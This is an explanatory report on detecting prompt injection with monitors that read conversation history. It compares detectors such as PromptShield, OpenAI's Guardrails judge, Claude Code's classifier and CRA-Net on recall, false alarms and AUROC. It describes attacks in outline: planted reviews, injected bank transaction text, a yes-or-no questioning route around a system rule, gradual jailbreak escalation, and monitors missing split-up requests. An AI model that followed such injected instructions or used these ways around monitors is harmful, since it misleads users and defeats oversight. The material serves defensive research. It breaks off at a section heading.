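# Detecting prompt injection by monitoring conversation history

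## What is prompt injection, and how is a detector judged?

Prompt injection is an attack on applications that use a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. The attacker gets text into the model's input that makes the model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. The name dates from 2022, when most LLM applications could do little more than reply with text. Many now run as agents, which are language models that use tools in repeated steps. An agent that can read and send a user's email can do real harm if it follows an attacker's instructions.

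Training has made models harder to hijack but hasn't made them safe, so developers also use monitors. A monitor is a separate check that reads some part of an interaction and flags suspected attacks. Its designer has to choose how much it reads. It might read only the newest message, or also the conversation history, which is every earlier message, reply and tool result. Whether the extra context helps depends on how injections work and on what counts as good detection.

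### One sequence of tokens

An LLM application usually combines the user's question with other text before passing it to the model. The input starts with the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the assistant's role, its rules and how to use its tools. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow in order, along with tool results, such as the text of a web page the model has opened. When the user writes again, the application typically resends all of this with the new message at the end. Software splits the input into tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The model computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next, adds a token to the end, and repeats.

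Special tokens mark where each part of the model's input starts and whose it is. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists the usual roles as system, developer, user, assistant and tool, and describes these labels as conventions that aren't backed by any separation in the architecture. A role marker is a token in the same sequence as the text it labels. It shifts the model's predictions, often by a lot, but a web page and the developer's rules still reach the model through the same channel.

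Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a website visitor types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Engineers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever interpreting the visitor's text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that an LLM has no equivalent place for such a fix. The model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions, so David C concluded that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

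### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can train the model to prefer some instructions over others. In an instruction hierarchy, the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with the first such training, in 2024. They wrote synthetic examples in which instructions at three levels conflicted, then trained GPT-3.5 to follow the higher-ranked instruction.

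This training changes how likely each token is. Say a system prompt tells an assistant to answer in English, and forty messages later a web page contains a request to answer in French. Both sentences are in the sequence when the model computes its next token. The training makes an English word far more likely, but by how much can vary with the request's phrasing, its position, and how closely the case resembles the training examples. If the model does produce a French word, that word joins the sequence and makes more French likely. The computation has no step that checks which instruction ranks higher and discards the other. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports cases in which a model internally gave too much weight to a lower-priority user request that conflicted with a system instruction.

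The most direct evidence on why the ranking fails comes from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They tested whether a model internally keeps track of who wrote what, using a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles (system, user, the model's private reasoning, its replies, and tool output) and trained the probe to identify which marker was present. Because the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only from the marker's effect on the activations.

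Then they ran the probe on real conversations, 200 for each of four models. When they put tool markers around messages that users had written, the probe still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text and never more than 20% of being tool output, although the trace of the tool marker should have dominated. Internally, the models represent text that sounds like a user in much the same way as text with a user marker on it.

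To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, keeping the command fixed and varying only the text around it. The success rate was 2% in the group of attempts where the probe scored the command as least like user text, and 70% in the group where it scored the command as most like user text. The surrounding text could also have affected success in some other way, though the relationship held when they controlled for the role stated in the text. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the percentages may not be the same for the largest commercial models.

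The same researchers found that position also has an effect. The further text was from the start of the input, the less strongly the probe identified it as a system prompt, and adding system markers made no difference. A developer's rule at the end of a very long system prompt may therefore carry less authority than its label suggests.

In their view, models still resist many attacks because they memorised similar ones in training and recognise the patterns. If so, good results on known attacks are weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones. The same is probably true of a monitor trained on the same collections of attacks.

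### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the user types the attack. For example, a cookery website's assistant might be instructed to discuss only recipes. A visitor tells it that the restriction ended this morning and asks for a limerick about trains, and the assistant writes one. The visitor has overridden the developer's instruction but harmed no one.

An indirect injection sits in material that the model reads. For example, a traveller asks an assistant to compare three hotels from their online reviews. The owner of one hotel has posted a review that asks AI systems to rank that hotel first, and the assistant does so. The victim here is the traveller, who typed nothing wrong, probably never saw the review, and has little reason to doubt the ranking.

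Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that when an application retrieves outside text, the line between data and instructions blurs, so an attacker can give the model instructions without having access to it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. Instructions on the page affected its answers even when the user could not see them. They also foresaw injections that spread from one email assistant to the next or persist in an assistant's memory. Their demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible, but they did not estimate how often the attacks would work.

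Agents have since created more places where hostile text can enter. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) gives two everyday examples: a web search that brings an injection into the agent's input, and a phishing email aimed at an agent that monitors an inbox. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, wrote the document with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

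A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce content that its safety training forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. It overlaps with direct injection, because a user may try to get forbidden content by overriding the system prompt. But the limerick was not a jailbreak, because safety training does not forbid limericks. And a user who gets forbidden content from a bare model by using a fictional story may not have overridden any developer's instructions.

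Researchers draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injection in different places. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a jailbreak as user text that conflicts with system rules and an injection as tool text that conflicts with the user's instructions, so direct injection doesn't fit clearly into either category. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) used "prompt injection" for inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, which includes jailbreaks. These differences make detectors harder to compare. A detector trained on jailbreaks may have learned mainly to spot harmful requests, so it could miss an injected request to rank a hotel first, which doesn't look harmful. Much of the controlled evidence on conversation history comes from jailbreak detection, so it may not apply to injected agents.

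### A two-cent transfer, and the state of the problem in 2026

The online bank bunq, which has more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant that answers questions about their accounts. The assistant retrieves their transactions, each with a description written by the sender of the money. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, sent a transfer of €0.02 with instructions in the description. When the recipient then asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions, it could deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. This is Blue41's own account of a test, not a theft, and the company sells protection for AI agents. Still, the flaw is the same as in the hotel review, in a product where money is at stake.

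In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for LLM applications for the third year running. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the attack would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers had not yet tried much. Either way, OWASP advises teams to assume that something will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP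 contributor, also wants monitoring that runs at the speed of the agents.

Measured results vary widely with the attacker's persistence. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also met a test of concealment. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks that people had developed against other models succeeded against some frontier models.

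Those numbers describe attackers who do not adapt to the target, or they count every failed attempt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.5–4% of tasks. When the testers could revise an injection in response to the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant agent and 95% against the least. This second test was harder for the agents, and its measure was also harsher because a task counted as lost if any attempt worked. That measure is closer to what a determined attacker cares about. A monitor has to deal with both successful injections and failed attempts, which may be the first visible sign of an attack.

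### Scoring a monitor

Most monitors give each case a score, with a higher score meaning greater suspicion. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags everything above it. Two numbers then describe the monitor's performance. Recall is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

In an invented test, a monitor scores three attacks at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless messages at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags two of the three attacks (67% recall) and one of the four harmless messages (a 25% false-positive rate). Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false alarm but lowers recall to 33%, even though the monitor is the same. Recall alone is therefore a poor measure of a monitor, since any monitor that flags everything reaches 100%. If adding conversation history raises both recall and the false-positive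 rate, the effect may be no different from lowering the threshold, so a fair comparison of monitoring with and without history has to hold one of the two rates fixed.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a monitor without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that the monitor scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The small test has three attacks and four harmless messages, which make 12 pairs. The attack at 0.9 scores above all four harmless messages, and the other two attacks score above three each. The attack therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83.

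AUROC can mislead because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose monitor A scores 90% of attacks above every harmless case and does no better than chance on the other 10%. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Monitor B scores every attack above 95% of harmless cases but below the other 5%, so its AUROC is also 0.95. If the operator tolerates a false-positive rate of only 1%, monitor A catches about 90% of attacks and monitor B catches none. For a system in use, recall at a low, fixed false-positive rate is usually more informative than AUROC.

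How low it needs to be depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose an agent service processes 1,000,000 tool results, of which 1% are attacks, and its monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. There are 10,000 attacks, and the monitor flags 9,500 of them. There are 990,000 harmless results, and it flags 9,900 of those. About half of its 19,400 flags are wrong, from a monitor that sounds excellent on paper. In general, if a share *p* of cases are attacks, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

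*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Keeping the same monitor and changing only the share of attacks gives:

| Attacks among 1,000,000 results | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases corresponds to the top row. A real mailbox is presumably much nearer the bottom row, or has an even smaller share of attacks. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help far more than any gain in recall. If 1% of cases are attacks, it would reduce false alarms from 9,900 to 990 and make about 91% of flags correct.

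It also matters whether false positives are counted per message or per conversation, particularly for agents. If an agent reads 50 harmless tool results during one job, and each has an independent 1% chance of setting off the monitor, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%. A service that halts the agent at every flag would interrupt that share of harmless jobs. Real errors are rarely independent, since a document that looks suspicious once tends to look suspicious again, so the true figure could be much lower. The false-positive rate reported for a monitor that reads the whole history may be either per message or per conversation.

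## What does an injection monitor read, and how does it decide?

The main choices in designing a monitor are which part of the interaction it reads, how often it runs, and how it turns what it reads into a score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls these the view, the cadence and the scoring function. The same language model can make a good or poor monitor depending on the view and cadence, so published results are hard to interpret without knowing both.

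Companies show their monitors very different parts of the conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier checks tool calls before they run. It reads only the user's messages and the tool calls, because Anthropic strips out the agent's own messages and the tool results. An injection on a web page therefore can't influence the classifier directly, but the classifier can't see the injection either, and a separate probe screens the tool results. In Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, by contrast, a language model reads the agent's full reasoning and looks for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal.

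A monitor could run once, when the conversation ends, but by then the agent may already have done something harmful, such as sending money to an attacker. Running it before every action is safer but takes more compute. In August 2026 Anthropic made its classifier, which checks every tool call, the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. To limit the compute used, the classifier first produces a single token, yes or no, and reasons at length only about the calls that this first step flags.

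### Four ways to use the history

The simplest monitor reads only the latest message. This takes little compute, but the monitor can't recognise an attack whose meaning depends on earlier messages. A monitor that reads the whole conversation has all the evidence, but that evidence is mixed in with a lot of harmless text.

A sliding window is a compromise between these, and Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, treat all three as settings of one parameter. Their study concerns jailbreaks, but the method would work for injections too. Each time the user writes, their scanner joins the last *W* user messages and scores them as one text. The conversation's score is the highest that any window has received:

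score = max over *t* of *s*(user messages *t* − *W* + 1 to *t*),

where *s* is an existing detector for single prompts. In a conversation with five user messages and *W* = 3, the windows contain message 1, messages 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. With *W* = 1 the scanner judges each message separately, and with *W* = 5 the last window is the whole conversation. One high-scoring window is enough to flag the conversation, which suits a setting where one successful attack is already a failure. Each window is also another chance of a false alarm.

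Their scanner leaves out the model's replies. How far back a monitor reads and whose messages it reads are separate decisions, so a monitor can cover a long history but include only some participants' messages.

A monitor that rereads earlier messages has more to process. Over a 20-message conversation, a monitor that reads only the newest message each time processes 20 messages in total, one that reads the latest ten processes 155, and one that rereads the whole conversation processes 210 (1 + 2 + … + 20).

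The fourth option is a running score. The monitor scores each message once and carries a number forward instead of the text. The hard part is how to combine the scores. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, shows why averaging fails. If every message in a conversation scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether there are four messages or twenty, so persistence never pushes the conversation over a threshold of 0.7. Corll's alternative starts from the highest score of any message and adds to it:

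score = peak + 0.45 × (share of messages with a match) + 0.15 × (attack categories beyond the first) + bonuses,

with a cap at 1. The bonuses apply when scores keep rising or the user keeps sending nearly the same message. Four messages at 0.5 in one category now score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the monitor blocks the conversation. Three clean messages and one at 0.3 score 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.41, and it goes through. The formula doesn't fully deliver on persistence, though. It uses the share of matching messages, not their number, so before any bonuses twenty out of twenty score the same as four out of four.

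Corll's detector caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. The 90.8% recall is probably too high an estimate, because Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences in the same categories that the detector's text patterns target. The detector caught none of the jailbreak conversations that escalate in innocent-sounding language, because its running score only adds up what the check on each message detects.

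A monitor can avoid this limit by tracking features of the conversation itself. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a monitor that updates a session score based on how far the topic has drifted, how much sensitive information has built up, and whether the model is refusing less often. Claude Code uses a much cruder running count, and goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

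### False alarms add up

False alarms build up over a chat's messages just as they do over an agent's tool results. If errors are independent, a monitor that checks every message with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>). To flag only 1% of those conversations, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per message.

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, measured a similar effect in jailbreak detection. Their test data contained each request both as one complete prompt and as a series of user messages. Their detector flagged 11% of the harmless requests when they were complete prompts. When it checked each message in a series separately, it flagged 51% of the harmless conversations. Including the earlier user messages in each check reduced this to 22%,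 and the detector also missed slightly fewer attacks.

A second classifier in the same study also flagged about 11% of the harmless complete prompts. It flagged every harmless conversation, with or without the earlier messages. Independent errors are unlikely to explain that. Qiu and Li had set both thresholds on complete prompts, and the opening messages of a conversation may look different. The test was also demanding, since about half of its harmless examples used harmful-sounding vocabulary. Still, an operator who tunes a monitor on complete prompts and then runs it on every message could get far more false alarms than the published rate suggests.

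### PromptShield, a trained classifier

One way to build the scoring function is to train a model on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) did this for indirect injection in *PromptShield*, aiming to make a detector that a company could run on all its traffic.

PromptShield divides requests to a language model into two kinds. An application request combines a developer's prompt with data from elsewhere, such as a passage to summarise, and the data may contain an injection. A conversational request is what someone types straight into a chatbot. PromptShield treats all conversational requests as harmless because users have little reason to attack themselves. This assumption excludes direct injection and would not hold for a chatbot that opens web pages. The "conversational data" includes only the first message of each chat and no tool calls,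 so PromptShield never reads a conversation history.

The training set had 20,000 examples, about half of them injections. The researchers made most of the injections by inserting new instructions into harmless application requests, using four known templates. Others came from HackAPrompt, a public hacking competition. They then trained Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to output 1 for an injection and 0 for anything else. They tested it on about 24,000 examples from other datasets, changing the phrases that introduced the injected instructions so that the detector couldn't succeed by memorising phrases from training.

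Because most real traffic is harmless, Jacob and colleagues chose a false-positive rate first and then found the threshold that produced it. PromptShield's recall was 94.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%, 87.8% at 0.5%, 65.3% at 0.1% and 47.5% at 0.05%. Its AUROC of 0.998 does not show this decline. A monitor that checks 20 messages per conversation would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% to flag only 1% of harmless conversations, and at that rate PromptShield misses more than half of the attacks.

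Older detectors did much worse on the same test. At a 1% false-positive rate, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks and Meta's PromptGuard caught 12.8%, although Meta had reported 71% on its own data. PromptGuard had the higher AUROC, 0.874 against 0.765, so an operator choosing between them by AUROC would have picked the wrong one for practical use. The comparison favours PromptShield, which was trained on the same four templates that appeared in the test. A version of PromptShield built on a smaller model, with 184 million parameters, caught only 43.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, so an operator who wants a small, fast monitor gives up a lot of recall.

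The figures at the strictest settings are shaky. The researchers set their thresholds on the test data and acknowledge they should have used separate data. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% would also mean at most 12 false alarms, even if all 24,000 test examples had been harmless. A version trained on only 5,000 examples had slightly higher recall at that rate, 50.7%, which suggests differences of a few points there are noise.

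They also tested whether the chat messages in the training set were useful. They trained a second version without them, set thresholds for both versions on harmless application requests, and compared the results:

| False-positive rate on application requests | Chats flagged, trained without chats | Chats flagged, trained with chats | Recall, trained without chats | Recall, trained with chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
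| 1% | 2.15% | 1.61% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.25% | 1.03% | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.38% | 0.18% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.06% | 70.9% | 53.7% |

Training on chats cut false alarms on chats at every threshold, by four-fifths at the strictest. Jacob and colleagues conclude that including chats doesn't greatly affect performance on application requests. That is fair at the 1% threshold, where recall fell by less than a percentage point, but at 0.05% it fell by 17 points, a large drop. Part of that drop may come from another difference between the training sets, since the one without chats was also smaller and had a higher share of attacks. Training on chats is probably still worthwhile for a company whose traffic is mostly chat. For a single application that never receives chat messages, Jacob and colleagues say that training on application data alone would do slightly better.

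### A language model as judge

A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as the monitor, without training it for the task. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check of this kind in Guardrails, a library of safety checks that developers can add to their applications. The model identifies the user's goal from the conversation, then compares that goal with a tool call before it runs and with the result after the tool responds. It returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the call or result doesn't match the goal, and the example configuration sets the threshold at 0.7.

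Suppose a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The agent calls a weather function, but also a function that wires $1,000 to an unknown recipient. The check blocks the transfer because it has nothing to do with the weather. It would also flag a weather result that included the user's bank balance. It is not meant to flag incomplete answers or clumsy actions that are related to the request.

PromptShield looks for injected text, while OpenAI's judge looks for actions and results that don't fit the request. The judge might catch a hijacked agent even if the injection used wording that no detector had seen before. It needs some history, since a tool call alone doesn't show what the user wanted. But a mismatch is an imperfect sign of an injection. When a planted review gets an assistant to rank one hotel first, the assistant is still comparing hotels, as the traveller asked.

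At launch, OpenAI reported results on 1,000 synthetic traces (records of an agent's messages and tool use), half of them attacks. The default judge, gpt-4.1-mini, had an AUROC of 0.993 and caught 98.6% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. In October 2025, a code change titled *Making evals multi-turn. Updating PI sys prompt* added 1,046 traces from AgentDojo, a simulated set of office, banking, Slack and travel tasks for testing agents against indirect injection. The default judge's AUROC fell to 0.973, and the share of attacks it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell to zero.

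By March 2026, OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* described another version of the benchmark, which used the AgentDojo traces and 537 synthetic attacks. AUROC was back up to 0.987, but recall at a 1% false positive rate was still zero.

The recall of zero looks worse than it is because only 97 of the traces were harmless, so a single false alarm puts the false alarm rate above 1%. Zero recall means that no attack scored higher than every harmless trace, which happens if one harmless trace ties for the top score. OpenAI also reports that 99.86% of flags were right when the judge caught 95% of attacks, which works out to two false alarms. The judge therefore caught at least 95% of attacks while flagging about 2% of harmless traces. With so few harmless traces, the true false alarm rate could be well under 1% or as high as 7%.

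The share of correct flags was also identical at 80%, 90% and 95% recall, probably because the judge gave the same confidence value to most attacks and to a harmless trace or two. If so, an operator couldn't reduce false alarms by raising the threshold without missing most attacks. The larger gpt-5 did better, with 58% recall at the 1% rate.

Using a language model as judge is also slow. The median delay was about 1.5 seconds with the default model and 4 seconds with gpt-5. The check runs before and after each tool call, so 20 tool calls would add about a minute with the default model if the checks ran one after another. The documentation still lists the delays from launch, but the judge no longer writes out its reasoning by default. OpenAI says that leaving out the reasoning cuts the median delay by 40% on average, so current delays may be shorter than the published ones.

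A code change in late 2025, *Adding multi-turn support to all LLM based guardrails*, also changed how much history the judge reads. It introduced a setting for how many user messages the judge uses to work out the user's goal. The default is 10, and a setting of 1 restricts it to the latest message. This sliding window is much like the one in the library's jailbreak check, for which OpenAI describes a limit of ten turns. An agent often makes many tool calls in response to one request, so ten user messages will usually cover everything the user has asked for. In a long chat, though, an early instruction could drop out of the window, and the judge might then flag an action that the user had requested. OpenAI's published results for the injection check don't compare one message with ten, so they don't show whether the longer window improves detection.

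## When does a monitor need the earlier turns?

Suppose a quiz company gives contestants an assistant that may discuss anything except the answer to tomorrow's final question. A contestant asks whether the answer is a city. In later messages she asks whether it is in Europe, whether a large river runs through it, and whether its name starts with a letter before M. She never asks for the answer directly, and each reply reveals very little. But twelve yes-or-no replies can single out one possibility among 4,096 (2<sup>12</sup>), and she soon works out that the answer is Budapest. She has got around the developer's instruction, but a monitor that reads only the newest message would have seen just one geography question at a time.

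A monitor may also need the history just to understand a message. If the contestant writes "and the other one?", she could mean a second river or the answer to a second question, and only the earlier messages show which.

A monitor can detect many attacks without the earlier turns. Pramod and colleagues define direct harm as a case where at least one message is harmful by itself, so a monitor needs no context. They contrast it with decomposition, in which someone splits a harmful task into requests that look harmless separately. In the harder version of their decomposition test, every other request is harmless and unrelated to the task, so a monitor has to remember the requests and work out which ones belong together. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, that even the full history of one conversation isn't enough if the pieces arrive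 in separate conversations.

Attackers have a reason to spread a harmful request over several turns. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), all three models gave much more harmful responses when a simulated user pursued a harmful aim over a conversation than when a single query contained the whole aim. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) reports a similar problem with picture stories, where the hateful meaning can lie in the sequence rather than in any one prompt or image.

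The history may also include a user's explanation showing that a harmful-sounding request is innocent. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) builds its test conversations around this situation. A monitor that scores the request alone would raise a false alarm. But an attacker can make up an explanation, so a monitor that trusts explanations will miss some attacks.

### A score for the whole session

Mishra and colleagues say a conversation shows "conversational risk accumulation" if it violates a policy as a whole, every turn scores below the threshold of a monitor that reads turns separately, and some monitor that uses the history could still detect the violation. By definition, the monitor that reads turns separately misses these conversations. It is still unknown how common they are and whether a real monitor can catch them without flagging too many harmless conversations.

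Their own monitor takes three measurements after each turn:

- **Drift.** It converts the user's opening request and a summary of the current conversation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how far apart they are.
- **Information.** It records what the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place, and weights each detail from 0.05 (public) to 0.35 (restricted). It then multiplies each total by the square of the share of the profile that is complete, so the last few details count for more than the first few.
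- **Refusals.** It fits a straight line to the model's refusals over roughly the last six turns, and the measurement rises if they are becoming rarer.

After scaling each measurement to between 0 and 1, the monitor combines them:

score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × information + 0.20 × decline in refusals.

The conversation's final score is its highest score at any turn. The quiz contestant would probably get past this monitor even though it reads the earlier turns, because she stays on one subject and the assistant never refuses her. The score would hardly move unless the developer had marked the quiz answer as sensitive.

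Mishra and colleagues also trained CRA-Net, a small neural network that receives these three measurements and five others, such as the length of the reply, and learns how to combine them over time. To test both monitors, they generated 1,200 conversations from templates, each with eight user messages. Half were attacks that split up a forbidden request, wore down the model's refusals, or collected details about a person. The other half were harmless conversations on matching topics. For each monitor, they set the threshold to catch 90% of attacks in one sample and then tested it on 240 other conversations:

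| Monitor | AUROC | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 0.598 | 67% |
| Worst single turn (highest drift) | 0.553 | 67% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the full transcript | 1.000 | 0% |

The weighted score is barely better than guessing, or than scoring each conversation by its worst turn. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model working from a fixed prompt, made no mistakes. Mishra and colleagues treat it as an upper bound rather than a practical monitor, because it is slow and costly, sends whole conversations to another company, and gives only one verdict per conversation. Cost seems the weakest of these objections, since at their estimate of $0.0003 per conversation, judging a million would cost about $300, or a few times that if the model reread everything after each message.

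None of these results shows that the history was necessary. The "worst turn" monitor measures drift from the opening message, so it already uses some history. GPT-4o-mini got a perfect score when it read the whole transcript, but Mishra and colleagues never gave it the turns one at a time, so it might have caught the attacks that way too.

### Templates, length and false alarms

CRA-Net's high score depended heavily on the templates. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each template in eight ways, then trained and tested again. CRA-Net's AUROC fell to 0.829, and it now flagged 42.5% of harmless conversations. On split-up requests, the main reason to monitor history, its AUROC was 0.417, which is worse than chance. A variant trained to disregard the type of attack had an overall AUROC of 0.919 but still flagged 17.5% of harmless conversations. The full-transcript judge's AUROC stayed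 at 1.000.

CRA-Net also did badly on most kinds of attack that were missing from its training. With the original templates, when its training included no attacks that collect personal details, it rated every harmless conversation as more suspicious than every such attack, for an AUROC of 0.000. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to a difference in style. The harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, whose names the software recognised, while the attacks used invented names that it often missed.

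Differences in length can be just as misleading. In CoSafe, a public collection of attack conversations, every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison case has one, so counting messages gives an AUROC of 1.000. The weighted score reached 0.9999. When Mishra and colleagues compared the same attacks with harmless chats that also had three user messages, the score's AUROC was 0.083. The harmless chats moved further from their opening subject than the attacks did.

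Both networks also raised many false alarms on real chats. Mishra and colleagues added two more kinds of attack and set the thresholds to catch 90% of attacks, as before. They then ran both networks on 1,000 chats from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that chatbot users have shared. CRA-Net flagged 80% of them and the variant flagged all of them. Raising CRA-Net's threshold until it flagged at most 1% of the chats cut its recall to 64%.

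The variant appears to do much better, with 100% recall and no false alarms, so Mishra and colleagues recommend it. But raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 took it from flagging every chat to flagging none. All 1,000 chats must have scored between those two values, and a slight shift in the scores could bring all the false alarms back. The reported recall also rises from 90% to 100% as the threshold goes up, which is impossible on a fixed set of attacks, so the 90% is probably the target rather than a measurement.

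The more encouraging result comes from attacks that people wrote. Mishra and colleagues tested CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic conversations, on 750 of these attacks and 222 ShareGPT chats, all with three user messages. Its AUROC was 0.919. With the threshold from the synthetic data, it caught only 21% of the attacks. A threshold that caught 90% would also have flagged 16% of the chats. The attacks and chats came from different collections, so the AUROC may partly reflect differences between the collections.

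Given the same full transcripts, the ready-made safety classifiers Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 had AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.695, although both had scored above 0.99 on the synthetic template conversations. A monitor's score on template conversations is evidently a poor guide to its score on human ones.

### The path of a conversation

A monitor could also ignore what the messages say and look only at how the conversation moves from one message to the next. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) convert each message into a point in an embedding space, where similar messages lie close together, so that a conversation becomes a path. They measure the path's length, the distance between its ends, how direct it is, and when it jumps suddenly. Simple classifiers then make a prediction from these measurements.

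The study's data came from a language model that attacked four targets, one of them a copy of itself, with Crescendo, a jailbreak method that escalates gradually. Each attack lasted up to eight turns. This produced 7,525 conversations. About 70% of the attacks succeeded, and the classifiers had to predict which ones. The data included no harmless conversations, so the study gives no false-positive rate for ordinary users and doesn't test whether the paths of attacks differ from those of normal chats.

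The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, almost entirely because of conversation length. Conversations ended as soon as an attack succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks always ran to eight turns. Removing the number of turns from the inputs made no difference, because longer conversations also have longer paths.

Ozmen and Majumdar estimate how much of the result was due to length. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, the distance between the group averages, in standard deviations, is

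*d* = √2 × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(AUROC),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The full data give *d* = 3.35. Conversations of equal length give at most 0.74. If length and shape are independent, their squared distances add up, so length accounts for 1 − 0.74²/3.35², or about 95% of the total.

To remove this effect, they kept the 2,926 attacks that had lasted at least six turns and cut each to its first six. They then cut more turns from the end to see how early a warning could come. For comparison, they ran Llama Guard 4, a Meta model that classifies harmful content, on the same shortened conversations:

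| Turns kept | AUROC, logistic regression on the path | AUROC, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.668 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.488 |

More history helps here, but not by much. Two turns give a weak signal, and four more raise the AUROC by 0.09. With all six turns, the classifier caught 72% of the attacks that would succeed, and 32% of its flags were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 43% of the attacks that would fail. These false alarms do little harm, since those users were attackers too, but they show how much successful and failed attacks overlap.

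The comparison is unfair to Llama Guard 4, which looks for harmful content rather than predicting whether an attack will work. The six-turn sample is also unusual, because only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successful attacks lasted that long. The table therefore describes slow attacks and leaves out most of the successful ones.

### A model that assesses the conversation before it replies

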